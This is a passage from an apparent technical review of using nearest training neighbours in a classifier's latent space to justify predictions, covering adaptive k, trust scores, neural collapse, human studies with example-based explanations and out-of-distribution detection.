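A single k has to work in both crowded and sparse parts of the latent space, so several methods choose k separately for each input. *k\*-Nearest Neighbors* (2017) describes one that also chooses the neighbours' weights. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) proposes smaller neighbourhoods where the data are strongly curved. In *Adaptive k Nearest Neighbors Classifier via Granular Ball Computing* (2026), the algorithm groups the training examples into balls, then uses the nearest ball to build a neighbourhood around the input and lets every example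 in that neighbourhood vote.

The rule that Balsubramani and colleagues propose is easy to follow by hand. It adds neighbours until one label has a clear lead. With dogs counted as +1 and cats as −1, it stops at the smallest k for which

|average of the k labels| > A/√k

The constant A sets how much evidence the rule requires. If no k meets the condition, the rule returns "don't know". For the picture at (3, 2) with A = 1, the average is 1 at k = 1, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it. The average is 0.33 against a threshold of 0.58 at k = 3, and 0.20 against 0.45 at k = 5. Even values of k give ties, so the rule returns "don't know". For the picture at (5.5, 2.5), among the dogs, the rule stops at k = 2 and returns "dog".

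The more values of k the rule checks, the more likely it is to find a clear lead by chance. The theoretical version therefore uses a threshold that rises with the number of training examples. The experiments used the simpler A/√k. On notMNIST, a set of letters in different fonts, the best fixed k was 10, with an accuracy of about 88%. The adaptive rule with A = 1 was more accurate and still gave an answer for every image. Accuracy fell steadily on inputs that needed much larger neighbourhoods, so the chosen k is a useful sign of how clear a case is. It does not show how close the neighbours are, because the rule uses only their order and labels. For the remote picture at (40, 2), the rule also stops at k = 2 and answers "dog".

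*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes NeighborAgg, which uses distances to judge whether to trust a prediction. It finds the K nearest training examples in every class and turns each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d). A small network then learns from held-out examples how to weigh these similarities against the classifier's class probabilities. The weights can differ by class and by rank, so the method can largely ignore, say, the eighth neighbour in a class where it carries no information. But the weights are the same for every input, so the neighbourhood adapts more to the class than to the individual picture.

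Xiong and colleagues varied K from 1 to 20 on a table of credit card customers. Performance improved at first and then levelled off. They suggest K = 5 for tabular data and K = 10 for images. With 1,000 classes, taking 10 neighbours from each would mean 10,000 neighbours for each prediction, which is far too many to show anyone.

Adaptive methods often gain little accuracy on ordinary data. Touza and colleagues fitted a formula that computes k from properties of the neighbourhood, such as its density and mix of labels. On their artificial data with 30% of labels flipped in the noisy half, the formula typically used about 6 neighbours in the checkerboard and 33 in the noisy half, and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.3%. On 12 public data sets, using original features and not latent codes, it seemed to gain 1.52 percentage points over the best single k during fitting, but the average gain on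 new examples was 0.01 points.

### Reporting more than one k

A justification should show how the result changes with k, whichever k is used for the decision. This takes almost no extra computation, because one sorted list of neighbours contains the votes for every smaller k. As a precedent from statistics, *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes methods that track how an estimate changes as the neighbourhood grows and choose a size at which it is stable.

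For a large training set, one could report label agreement at k = 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, together with the size of the predicted class. In the small example, the picture at (5.5, 2.5) gets "dog" at every k from 1 to 5, while the picture at (3, 2) switches from "dog" to "cat". Someone who saw only k = 1 for the second picture would think "dog" had full support. The main k should be fixed in advance, because someone who chose it after seeing the votes could justify either label.

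The picture at (40, 2) also gets "dog" at every k from 1 to 5, so each agreement figure should appear with the distance to the k-th neighbour. At k = 3, that distance is 36.5 for the remote picture and 2.06 for the one at (5.5, 2.5).

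## Does strong support mean that the prediction is probably right?

When inputs resemble the training data, a good classifier is usually right whatever its neighbours look like. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network that classified 92.92% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so a prediction picked at random had a 93% chance of being right. Strong support is evidence for a prediction only if it raises that chance. It also has to compete with a measure of certainty that the network provides for free. The softmax function turns the class scores s_c into positive numbers that add up to 1:

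p_c = exp(s_c) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The largest of these numbers is the **softmax confidence**. For the picture at (3, 2), where "dog" leads "cat" by 0.25, it is 0.56.

Gogulapati compared softmax confidence with a simple form of closeness, the distance from an image's code to the centre of the predicted class. Among the 5,000 test images closest to their centres, 48 predictions were wrong, an error rate of about 1% compared with 7% overall. Predictions were therefore more likely to be correct for images close to their centres. But among the 5,000 images with the highest softmax confidence, only 8 predictions were wrong.

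The **AUROC**, a common summary of such comparisons, is here the chance that a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Distance to a centre scored 0.822 and softmax confidence 0.923. These results come from one training run, and distances to individual neighbours might do better.

### The trust score

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposes a score that compares the predicted class with the nearest other class.

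1. For every training example, measure how far one must go to reach k examples of its own class. A long distance means that the example lies in a sparse region.
2. In each class, drop the fraction α of examples with the longest distances, since these may be outliers or mislabelled.
3. For a new input, find the nearest remaining example of the predicted class and the nearest remaining example of any other class.
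4. Divide the two distances:

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

A score above 1 means that a nearest-neighbour classifier using the remaining examples would make the same prediction. Huang and colleagues' nonconformity ratio is roughly the inverse of this score, but uses several neighbours per class.

Without step 2, the picture at (3, 2) has a trust score of 1.00/0.50 = 2 for "dog". Now suppose we drop up to a third of each class, judging sparseness by each example's distance to its nearest neighbour in the same class. The three cats are equally spaced, so we keep them all. The dog at (3.5, 2) is slightly more isolated than the other two, so we drop it. The nearest remaining dog is 2.00 away, and the score falls to 0.5. Three examples per class are far too few for this step, but the change shows that a high score can depend on a single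 training example.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a sufficiently high trust score implies that the classifier makes the same prediction as the best possible classifier, and a sufficiently low score implies that it makes a different one. Even a very high trust score does not guarantee a correct prediction, because the best classifier still makes mistakes where pictures of different classes share a code. The theorem also assumes that when an input is clearly closer to the dense region of one class than to that of another, the closer class is more probable. For latent codes, this assumption is a large part of what we would like to establish.

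"Enough data" can also mean a very large number of examples. The bound on the error in locating a class's dense region shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. With d = 10, halving that term takes about a million times as many examples.

In experiments on five small tables of measurements, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. This held for neural networks, random forests (votes among many decision trees) and logistic regression. On a small digit dataset, the advantage shrank as the network became more accurate.

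The results on larger image collections were much weaker. The networks classified 99.07% of MNIST, 95.45% of SVHN and 93.56% of CIFAR-10 correctly, and the trust score gave little or no improvement over softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 70.48%, Jiang and colleagues call the outcome "essentially a negative result". To save time, they skipped the filtering step on images and compressed the codes to 20 numbers, but they report that neither filtering nor using a different late layer made much difference.

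Xiong and colleagues later compared the trust score with softmax confidence and with NeighborAgg, which learns to combine neighbour distances with class probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Data | Classifier | Confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (table) | logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letters (table) | neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
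| Satellite data (table) | logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Satellite data (table) | neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
| Credit cards (table) | logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| Credit cards (table) | neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |
| MNIST | neural network | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| FashionMNIST | neural network | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10 | neural network | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.875 |

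The trust score did better in some comparisons and worse in others, and with random forests it did worse on all three tabular datasets. Its largest gain was for logistic regression on the letters dataset, probably because logistic regression is limited to straight boundaries between classes, while nearest-neighbour boundaries can curve. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it did better than Jiang and colleagues had found, so the result must depend on the network as well as the data.

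NeighborAgg was at least as good as either score alone in every row, which suggests that neighbours and confidence often contain different information. But adding a distance can also make the results worse. When Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine distance with softmax confidence and a related measure of uncertainty, the AUROC fell from 0.924 without distance to 0.881 with it. Gogulapati suggests that confident predictions differ so little in confidence that small random differences in distance change their order. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) surveys earlier evaluations and concludes that elaborate alternatives rarely detect errors better than confidence scores do.

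### Is credibility a probability of being right?

Papernot and McDaniel checked credibility with **reliability diagrams**. They sorted test images into bins by credibility and plotted the accuracy in each bin. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of the predictions in the bin around 0.7 would be correct, and the bars would rise along the diagonal.

On MNIST, SVHN and the traffic signs, the bars for softmax confidence were closer to the diagonal than those for credibility. Papernot and McDaniel still prefer credibility, because softmax confidence is above 0.8 for almost all images, whereas credibility covers the whole range on harder data such as SVHN.

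This is a weak argument for ordinary inputs. A score that gives true probabilities must average to the network's accuracy, so for a network that is right 90.6% of the time, it must be high for most images. Credibility is spread out largely because it is defined as a rank among calibration examples. If most of those examples were easy, even a prediction with a credibility of 0.3 may be almost certainly right. Softmax confidence is not a true probability either. On 1,000 images kept out of training, Gogulapati's network had an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%.

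High credibility was more useful for finding mistakes in the data. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images whose prediction had high credibility but differed from the label. The images they show include a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9 and a house number 5 labelled as a 1. Others are ambiguous, such as a digit that the writer seems to have corrected from 5 to 0. They found no mislabelled traffic signs. They don't report how many of the retrieved images had wrong labels, or whether softmax confidence would have found the same ones. But the examples show that when a well-supported prediction disagrees with the label, the label is sometimes wrong.

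### Neighbours in language models

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, measured how well wrong labels in training data can be found from nearest neighbours. They further trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge pairs of sentences. The latent code was the last layer's activations for a special token that stands for the whole text.

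In one experiment, 10% of 1,666 SNLI training pairs were given wrong labels. For each validation pair, the nearest training pair was flagged if its label differed from BERT's prediction. Of the flagged pairs, 84% had a wrong label, and the method found 73% of all the wrong labels. Finding as many by checking the training pairs in order of their loss would have meant going through about 65% of them.

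Rajani and colleagues also used the neighbours' labels in place of the model's prediction whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold chosen on validation data. Accuracy on SNLI hardly changed. On ANLI, a collection of pairs that people wrote to fool language models, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.5% for BERT and from 44.4% to 47.9% for RoBERTa. The neighbours' labels can therefore be better evidence than the model's output on hard examples, though more than half of the answers on ANLI were still wrong.

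Rajani and colleagues also tested whether the retrieved examples matter for training. They removed the 10% of SNLI training pairs that appeared most often as neighbours and trained BERT again. Its performance dropped by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after they removed the same number of random pairs. They conclude that a prediction is closely tied to its neighbours. But the experiment measured overall performance, so it shows that frequently retrieved examples are valuable to the model as a whole, not that a particular prediction depends on its own neighbours.

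### The circularity objection

Training pulls the codes of each class together, which makes the classes easy for the linear head to separate. The same training therefore affects both the head's output and which examples are neighbours. If the network places a picture of a cat among the dogs, the head will probably output "dog" and the neighbours will probably be dogs. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the prediction is right.

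**Neural collapse** is the extreme case. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020). When training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the codes of each class tend to gather at a single point, the class mean. The head's decision also approaches choosing the class with the nearest mean.

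Let μ_c be the mean of class c, h the code of a new input and a the class that the head predicts. If the collapse is complete, every training example of class c lies at the same distance from the input, ‖h − μ_c‖. The head predicts a because ‖h − μ_a‖ is the smallest of these distances, so the training examples of class a are nearer than all the others. If class a has at least k training examples, all k neighbours have the predicted label.

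This holds for any h, so it holds for wrong predictions as well as right ones. If all the dogs lie at (5, 2) and all the cats at (2, 3), a picture of a cat with the code (4, 2) is 1 unit from every dog and 2.24 units from every cat. The head outputs "dog", all the nearest neighbours are dogs, and even the trust score is 2.24, well above 1. Label agreement is 1 for every input, so its AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones is 0.5.

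Comparing distances adds little in this case. Collapse also makes the class means equally far from the centre of the codes. Taking that centre as the origin,

‖h − μ_c‖² − ‖h − μ_a‖² = 2(μ_a − μ_c) · h

In a collapsed network, the head's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean, so the right-hand side is proportional to the difference between the head's scores for a and c. The only new information is how close the input is to the predicted class's mean.

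Real networks do not reach this extreme. In Yadav and Chaudhuri's test on CIFAR-10, the nearest last-layer neighbour disagreed with the network's prediction for 12% of the images. Support can also be useful even though it comes from the same code as the prediction, since softmax confidence comes from that code too and detects errors well. The value of support depends on how much the neighbours add to softmax confidence.

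Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured this on networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They compared the distance to neighbours from the predicted class with the distance to neighbours from any class, after removing the directions in which the codes vary most. When each distance was used alone, restricting the search to the predicted class raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When each was combined with softmax confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because the confidence already contained most of the information that the neighbours' class had added.

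Shin and Kim also chose the weight of each part of the combined score by its performance on ordinary photographs. Softmax confidence received 70% to 95% of the weight in their five main networks, with the least in the network where it was worst at detecting errors.

### Where could independent evidence come from?

The objection to label agreement holds even though new inputs do not collapse as the training examples do, a result reported by Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022). The derivation above allows the new code to lie anywhere, so once the training codes have collapsed, all the neighbours have the same label even if the test codes are widely scattered.

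Distances still differ despite the scatter, and the differences carry some information. Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, measured the average distance to the three nearest training examples on ImageNet.

| Network | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3.985 | 4.099 | 2.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1.434 | 1.565 | 9.1% |
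| MobileNetV3-Large | 3.588 | 3.614 | 0.7% |

The neighbours of wrong predictions were farther away in all three networks, but by so little that distance alone is unlikely to identify many errors. In Gogulapati's experiment, distance to the class centre was 28% greater for errors. Its correlation with confidence was only moderate (0.39), but it still made the combined score worse, so a measure that differs from confidence doesn't necessarily add much useful information.

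In earlier layers, examples have been pulled less towards their class means. Schneider tested these layers by mixing the network's output for an image with its average output for the three nearest training examples, giving that average 12% of the weight. For a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was practically unchanged when the neighbours came from the last layer, but rose by 1.0 percentage point when they came from before the last block of layers. On CIFAR-100, it rose by 0.7 points with the last layer and 1.9 with the earlier one. Going back much further would not help, because the first layers separate the classes poorly.

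Another option is to search labelled examples that were not used to train the network. In the collapsed case, the held-out examples near the dogs' point include cats that the network also misplaces there. If 7% of these examples are cats, label agreement around that point will average 93%. This is how often "dog" is right in that region, so the agreement measures the network's local accuracy instead of just reflecting its prediction.

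This approach requires extra labelled data, and a small reference set may have no examples close to a given input. Gogulapati computed class centres from 1,000 held-out images, yet distance still did worse than confidence. That is only a partial test, because Gogulapati first removed the 69 images that the network had misclassified, the ones that could have lowered the support for a wrong prediction.

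One could also find the neighbours with a separately trained encoder, a network that computes codes but doesn't make the prediction. Jiang and colleagues did something roughly similar with the tables of measurements, where their method worked best. They searched among the original measurements, which the classifier had not rearranged. But neighbours from a second encoder don't show how the classifier represents the input. If both networks learned from the same labels, they may also make the same mistakes.

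### Support for wrong answers

Wrong labels in the training set do less damage when they are random. Schneider found that consulting neighbours improved accuracy more as a larger share of CIFAR-10 training images was given random labels. With 32% of the labels shuffled, the gain in accuracy rose from 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points in one network and from 0.8 to 2.6 in another. Schneider infers that the latent code of a mislabelled image still lies near its true class, where correctly labelled images can outvote it.

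Consistent mistakes are harder to detect. If annotators label every wolf in a collection as a dog, a new picture of a wolf will have neighbours labelled as dogs at any k and in any layer that groups similar animals. Held-out examples would not help, because the same annotators labelled them, and a test set with the same mistake would count the prediction as correct. Looking at the pictures might reveal the mistake, as it did with the sixes labelled 0 in Keane and Kenny's example.

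Neighbours can also have correct labels but be linked to the input by an irrelevant feature. In an example from Rajani and colleagues, the first sentence of a pair describes a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air. The second says that his feet are not touching the ground, which follows from the first, but BERT classified the pair as a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs all mentioned colours and were all labelled as contradictions, apparently correctly. Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT had come to associate colour words with contradiction. LIME, a method that estimates the importance of each word by changing the text, also ranked the colour words highly.

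They then trained BERT on additional pairs in which people had made small edits to reverse the correct answer. BERT now classified this pair correctly, but the new data introduced another false cue. The word "not" appeared in about 60% of the enlarged training set, up from 37% of the original. For a second pair, BERT's answer changed from the correct "neutral" to "contradiction". All four of that second pair's nearest neighbours contained "not", and three were labelled as contradictions. After the extra training, accuracy fell by 10% on pairs that contained a negation and whose second sentence followed from the first.

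## Do neighbours help people to judge a prediction?

Rajani and colleagues, who are experts on language models, noticed the colour words among BERT's neighbours, but other people might see nothing odd there. Experiments with people measure how well participants predict the model's answer, how well they decide whether to accept it, and whether they find faults in the model or its data. Success at one does not imply success at another. For example, someone may correctly predict that a classifier will call a wolf a dog but not know that the training labels caused the mistake.

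Many studies measure whether people like or trust an explanation, rather than any of these outcomes. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of them found a benefit. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, with over 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendations, even incorrect ones.

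### Predicting the classifier's answer

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label pictures as related to baseball. In this classifier, a pre-trained network turns each picture into a code of 4,096 numbers, and a random forest uses the code to label the picture. Each participant saw three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each picture. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours.

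Glasgow and colleagues found the neighbours using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar codes together on a flat map, and then measured Euclidean distance on that map. The map distorts some distances, so the four pictures shown were not always the nearest in the original latent space. The table gives the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

| Block | Group without neighbours | Group with neighbours in blocks 2 and 3 |
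|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The difference of 1.5 in the last block is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Glasgow and colleagues had chosen the pictures so that the classifier was right on 14 in every block. Anyone who recognised baseball and always predicted that the classifier would be right would have scored 14. The group with neighbours scored barely more than that, and the other group scored less.

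The benefit depended on which neighbours appeared, and participants did better when more of the four matched the classifier's answer. Many of the chosen pictures had neighbours from the other class, so the effect could differ on an ordinary collection of pictures.

Participants also judged for themselves whether each picture was about baseball. The group shown neighbours was right 98.9% of the time in the first block, before the neighbours appeared, but only 92.4% and 93.4% of the time afterwards. The other group stayed at about 98%. Neighbours can therefore make a person's own judgement worse, which is a serious drawback if that person is supposed to check the classifier.

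A display meant to help people predict the model's output could label each neighbour with the model's own prediction. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment on loan applications, labelled the three nearest training examples this way. The true labels are more useful for judging whether the prediction is correct.

### Why neighbours can make a wrong answer convincing

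*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that labels a photograph of an Elegant Tern as a Caspian Tern, a similar-looking seabird. If users see only the nearest Caspian Terns, all the examples look like the bird in the photograph. Users who have never heard of Elegant Terns then have little reason to reject the label. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people who saw examples from the predicted class accepted 81.5% of the wrong predictions on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

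Their alternative, **probable-class nearest neighbours**, takes the K classes with the highest softmax confidence and, from each one, shows the training image whose latent code is closest to the input's by Euclidean distance. With K = 5, the user sees one image each of a Caspian, Elegant, Least, Forster's and Arctic Tern.

The same images can also improve the classifier's predictions. A second network, the comparator, looks at the input x together with n_c, the nearest example of class c. Its output S is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the two images show the same class. The new score multiplies this number by the original confidence:

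new score of c = p_c × S(x, n_c)

For the tern, the classifier gave "Caspian" a confidence of 64% and "Elegant" 31%. The comparator's outputs were 0.33 for "Caspian" and 0.99 for "Elegant". Multiplying each confidence by the comparator's output gives new scores of 0.21 and 0.31, so "Elegant" becomes the top prediction.

With ten likely classes, this raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59% on birds, from 89.73% to 91.06% on cars and from 85.82% to 86.31% on dog breeds. Weaker bird classifiers gained up to 11.78 percentage points. However, the classifier took about seven times as long to run.

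Nguyen and colleagues trained the comparator on pairs of similar images, some from the same class and some from different classes that the classifier rated as likely. Ranking the likely classes by the comparator's output alone gave 87.72% accuracy on birds, while ranking them by cosine similarity between the classifier's codes gave 60.20%. The neighbours therefore helped mainly because the comparator had learned to detect differences that cosine similarity did not capture.

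Nguyen and colleagues then tested the display on 60 people without special knowledge of birds. Each person saw 30 photographs and decided whether to accept the predicted species. The predictions were wrong for half of the photographs in the experiment.

| Result | Five examples of the predicted class | One example from each of five likely classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
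| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Seeing several species made people reject more correct predictions as well as more wrong ones. Rejections rose by 27 percentage points for wrong predictions but only 11 for correct ones, so people became better at telling them apart. *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, a later presentation by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, also reports that accuracy rose from 63.55% to 69.21% on dog breeds.

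The result would look different in ordinary use, because the improved bird classifier is wrong only 11.41% of the time. If people accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge about 83% of predictions correctly with examples of one class and 76% with examples of five. Accepting every prediction would be right 89% of the time. Out of 100 photographs, people shown five classes would catch about three more errors than people shown one, but they would also reject about ten more correct predictions. Showing five classes would raise overall accuracy only if the classifier were wrong more than about 29% of the time. It could still be worthwhile where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary check, as with a serious disease.

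### Nearest unlike neighbours

The most general form of this idea is to show **nearest unlike neighbours**, the closest training examples from classes other than the predicted one. For the picture at (3, 2), which the linear head labels "dog", the nearest unlike neighbour is the cat at (3, 3). The cat is 1.00 away, and the nearest dog is 0.50 away. The trust score uses the same two distances, but a person who sees the pictures can also judge whether the input looks more like the dog or the cat.

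Such comparisons are familiar in medicine. *Within the MDT Room* (2026) cites physicians who said they routinely compare normal with abnormal images. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) lists past cases with different diagnoses, alongside similar cases, as a common kind of explanation.

Nearest unlike neighbours can also serve as counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to differ to get another label. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, look for them in latent space for this purpose. But a real photograph of a cat usually differs from a photograph of a dog in many ways, including the background and the lighting, so the comparison alone doesn't show which difference would change the label.

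Every input has a nearest neighbour from another class, so the presence of one is no reason to doubt the prediction. The point (5.5, 2.5) lies among the dogs, 0.71 from the nearest dog and 2.55 from the nearest cat. A display that puts one cat beside one dog would look equally balanced there and at (3, 2) unless it also gave the distances or the class scores.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried a different remedy that uses only the predicted class. They recruited 98 native English speakers to judge a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. One group saw the three nearest examples of the predicted digit. The other saw three examples close to the digit's typical shape in the regions that mattered most for recognising it. The formula that ranks these examples does not include the new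 image.

People who saw the nearest neighbours rated wrong predictions as more correct than the other group did, with averages of 2.83 and 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings of correct predictions were almost identical, at 4.35 and 4.33. Wrong predictions probably seemed more correct because the nearest examples of a wrong digit include oddly written ones that resemble the input, while typical examples make the mismatch easier to see. The two groups did not differ in trust or satisfaction. Since everyone saw examples of some kind, the experiment can't show whether nearest neighbours were better than no examples.

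### Studies with doctors

Ud Din and colleagues found that example-based explanations had the most consistently positive results in medical imaging. In one of the studies they reviewed, the accuracy of 16 clinicians rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. In another, ten clinicians judged predictions better when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. A third study, with six clinicians, found that prototypes and related explanations increased confidence in incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.

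The evidence is limited because only 11 of the 51 studies used examples, and several of those showed artificially altered images instead of real neighbours. Ud Din and colleagues also rate 31 of the 51 at high risk of bias, partly because so few clinicians took part.

A direct comparison with another kind of explanation was less favourable to examples. In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which came with either a box around the suspicious region or a typical image of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was correct, the physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with the box and 85.3% with the typical image. When the advice was wrong, these figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, with no clear difference between the two explanations. The typical images were not nearest neighbours, so closer matches might have worked better.

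Doctors can also use similar images when there is no prediction to judge. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, a study from 2025, tested a system that retrieves similar lung scans for radiologists in training. The trainees diagnosed 35.7% of cases correctly without it and 53.6% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.302). An earlier study of the same system had found a significant improvement, from 18.4% to 33.6%. But in that study, the doctors could not consult any other source when they worked without the system, so the comparison favoured the system. *Mind the gap*, a review of such systems, adds that even a very similar scan can mislead if nobody has reliably confirmed its diagnosis.

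*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. Ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. The model compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical parts that it learned from the training images. The prediction reduced the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change was not statistically significant. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the sonographers felt more confident with the explanations, but neither their trust in the model nor their reliance on it changed significantly. Some of the ten performed worse with the explanations.

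### Finding faults in the model or data

Most evidence that neighbours help people find faults comes from researchers' own investigations. For example, Lee and colleagues discovered near-identical video frames in their training and test sets. For a classifier that uses a neighbour vote, *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* recommends looking at the neighbours of wrong predictions on held-out data. If those neighbours tend to have the wrong labels, what they have in common may suggest a better latent space or distance measure.

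It can be hard to infer the cause of a prediction from its neighbours. Stock and Cissé, who were studying racial bias in image classifiers, gave the example of a photograph of Barack Obama that a network labelled "basketball". One possible explanation was that the network associated black people with basketball. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved ten neighbours of the photograph, of which seven showed black players and three showed white players, but they thought that the football in Obama's photograph had also contributed to the label.

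The tennis players who appeared as neighbours once the football was gone were all white, mostly dressed in white and with one hand in the air, against a green background. Obama's skin colour was the same in both versions of the photograph, so it cannot explain the change by itself. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that it could still have contributed to the first label.

The cropping is stronger evidence than the neighbours. The search covered only the predicted class, and most photographs of basketball contain a ball, so it would probably have returned pictures with basketballs even if the network had ignored the football. The players also resembled Obama in their white clothing and the position of their arms, and the neighbours cannot show which of these similarities affected the label. However, cropping also removed some of the background and changed Obama's position in the frame, and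 either change might have affected the label. A better test would cover only the ball with a patch of matching background. A test for racial bias would need many pairs of photographs that differ in the person's skin colour but have the same ball, clothing, pose and setting.

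## What happens to support when the input is far from the training data?

A nearest-neighbour search always returns training examples, however far away the input is, as it did for the picture at (40, 2). Suppose the small network for dogs and cats receives an X-ray of a hand and computes the code (60, 20). The three nearest training examples are all dogs, at distances of 56.6, 57.9 and 59.3. With the ten calibration scores used earlier, "dog" has a nonconformity of 0 and therefore a credibility of 1.0, the highest possible value. The picture at (3, 2), which lies among the training examples, had a credibility of only 0.4 for its best label.

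The nearest cat is 59.5 away, only 5% farther than the nearest dog. Counting labels does not reflect how small this difference is. The trust score does, because it is the distance to the nearest cat divided by the distance to the nearest dog, which is 1.05 here. But a picture halfway between the dogs and the cats would also get a score near 1, so the trust score cannot distinguish a remote input from an ambiguous one.

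The linear head does no better. Its lead for "dog" is 60 − 20 − 0.75 = 39.25, so its softmax confidence is within about 10⁻¹⁷ of 1. Moving the code farther in the same direction increases the lead.

Cosine distance also does not show that an input is far from the training data. The codes (60, 20) and (6, 2) lie on the same line from the origin, so they have the same cosine distance to every training example, although (6, 2) is only 1.00 away from two of the dogs. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours uses cosine distance at every layer, but using more layers does not always help. In a network made only of rectifiers and weighted sums without constants, multiplying every pixel by 10 multiplies the code at every layer by 10, so the neighbours at every layer and the credibility stay the same.

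### Why credibility often falls anyway

An **out-of-distribution input** comes from a different source than the training data. Papernot and McDaniel tested two kinds. The first was images from another data set in the same format. The network trained on handwritten digits was given letters from A to J, and the network trained on house numbers was given photographs of animals and vehicles. The second was each network's own test images, rotated by 45 degrees.

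| Training data | Test images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | rotated MNIST digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | rotated SVHN digits | 18% | 33% |

These credibilities are very low. For ordinary images, credibility should average at least about 50%, because it is never lower than the true label's p-value, and the conformal guarantee implies that this p-value averages at least that much.

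Credibility falls when the neighbours' labels disagree, within a layer or between layers. Distance to the neighbours cannot explain the drop, because it does not enter the calculation. Suppose a digit classifier has four layers, and we find the 75 nearest neighbours of a letter at each. All the neighbours at the last layer are threes, but only 25 are at each of the other layers. The nonconformity of "3", which counts the neighbours with other labels, is then 150 out of 300. If only 6% of the calibration digits score that high, "3" gets a p-value of 0.06. A search of the last layer alone would have found only threes, so dropping the early layers to save memory may also remove this protection.

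The comparison with softmax confidence is less clear than the table suggests. Softmax confidence is above 80% for almost all ordinary images, so it fell too. With ten classes, it also cannot go below 10%, whereas credibility can reach 0. Averages also do not show how many unfamiliar images a threshold would catch. A mean credibility of 15% could mean that every photograph gets about 15%, or that 15% of the photographs get 100% and the rest get 0.

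### Measuring the distance to the k-th neighbour

A more direct approach is to measure the closeness that a count of labels leaves out. The method of Sun and colleagues does this in three steps:

1. Scale the latent code of every training example to length 1 and store it.
2. Scale the new input's code in the same way, and find the Euclidean distance r_k to its k-th nearest stored code.
3. Reject the input as out-of-distribution if r_k exceeds a threshold.

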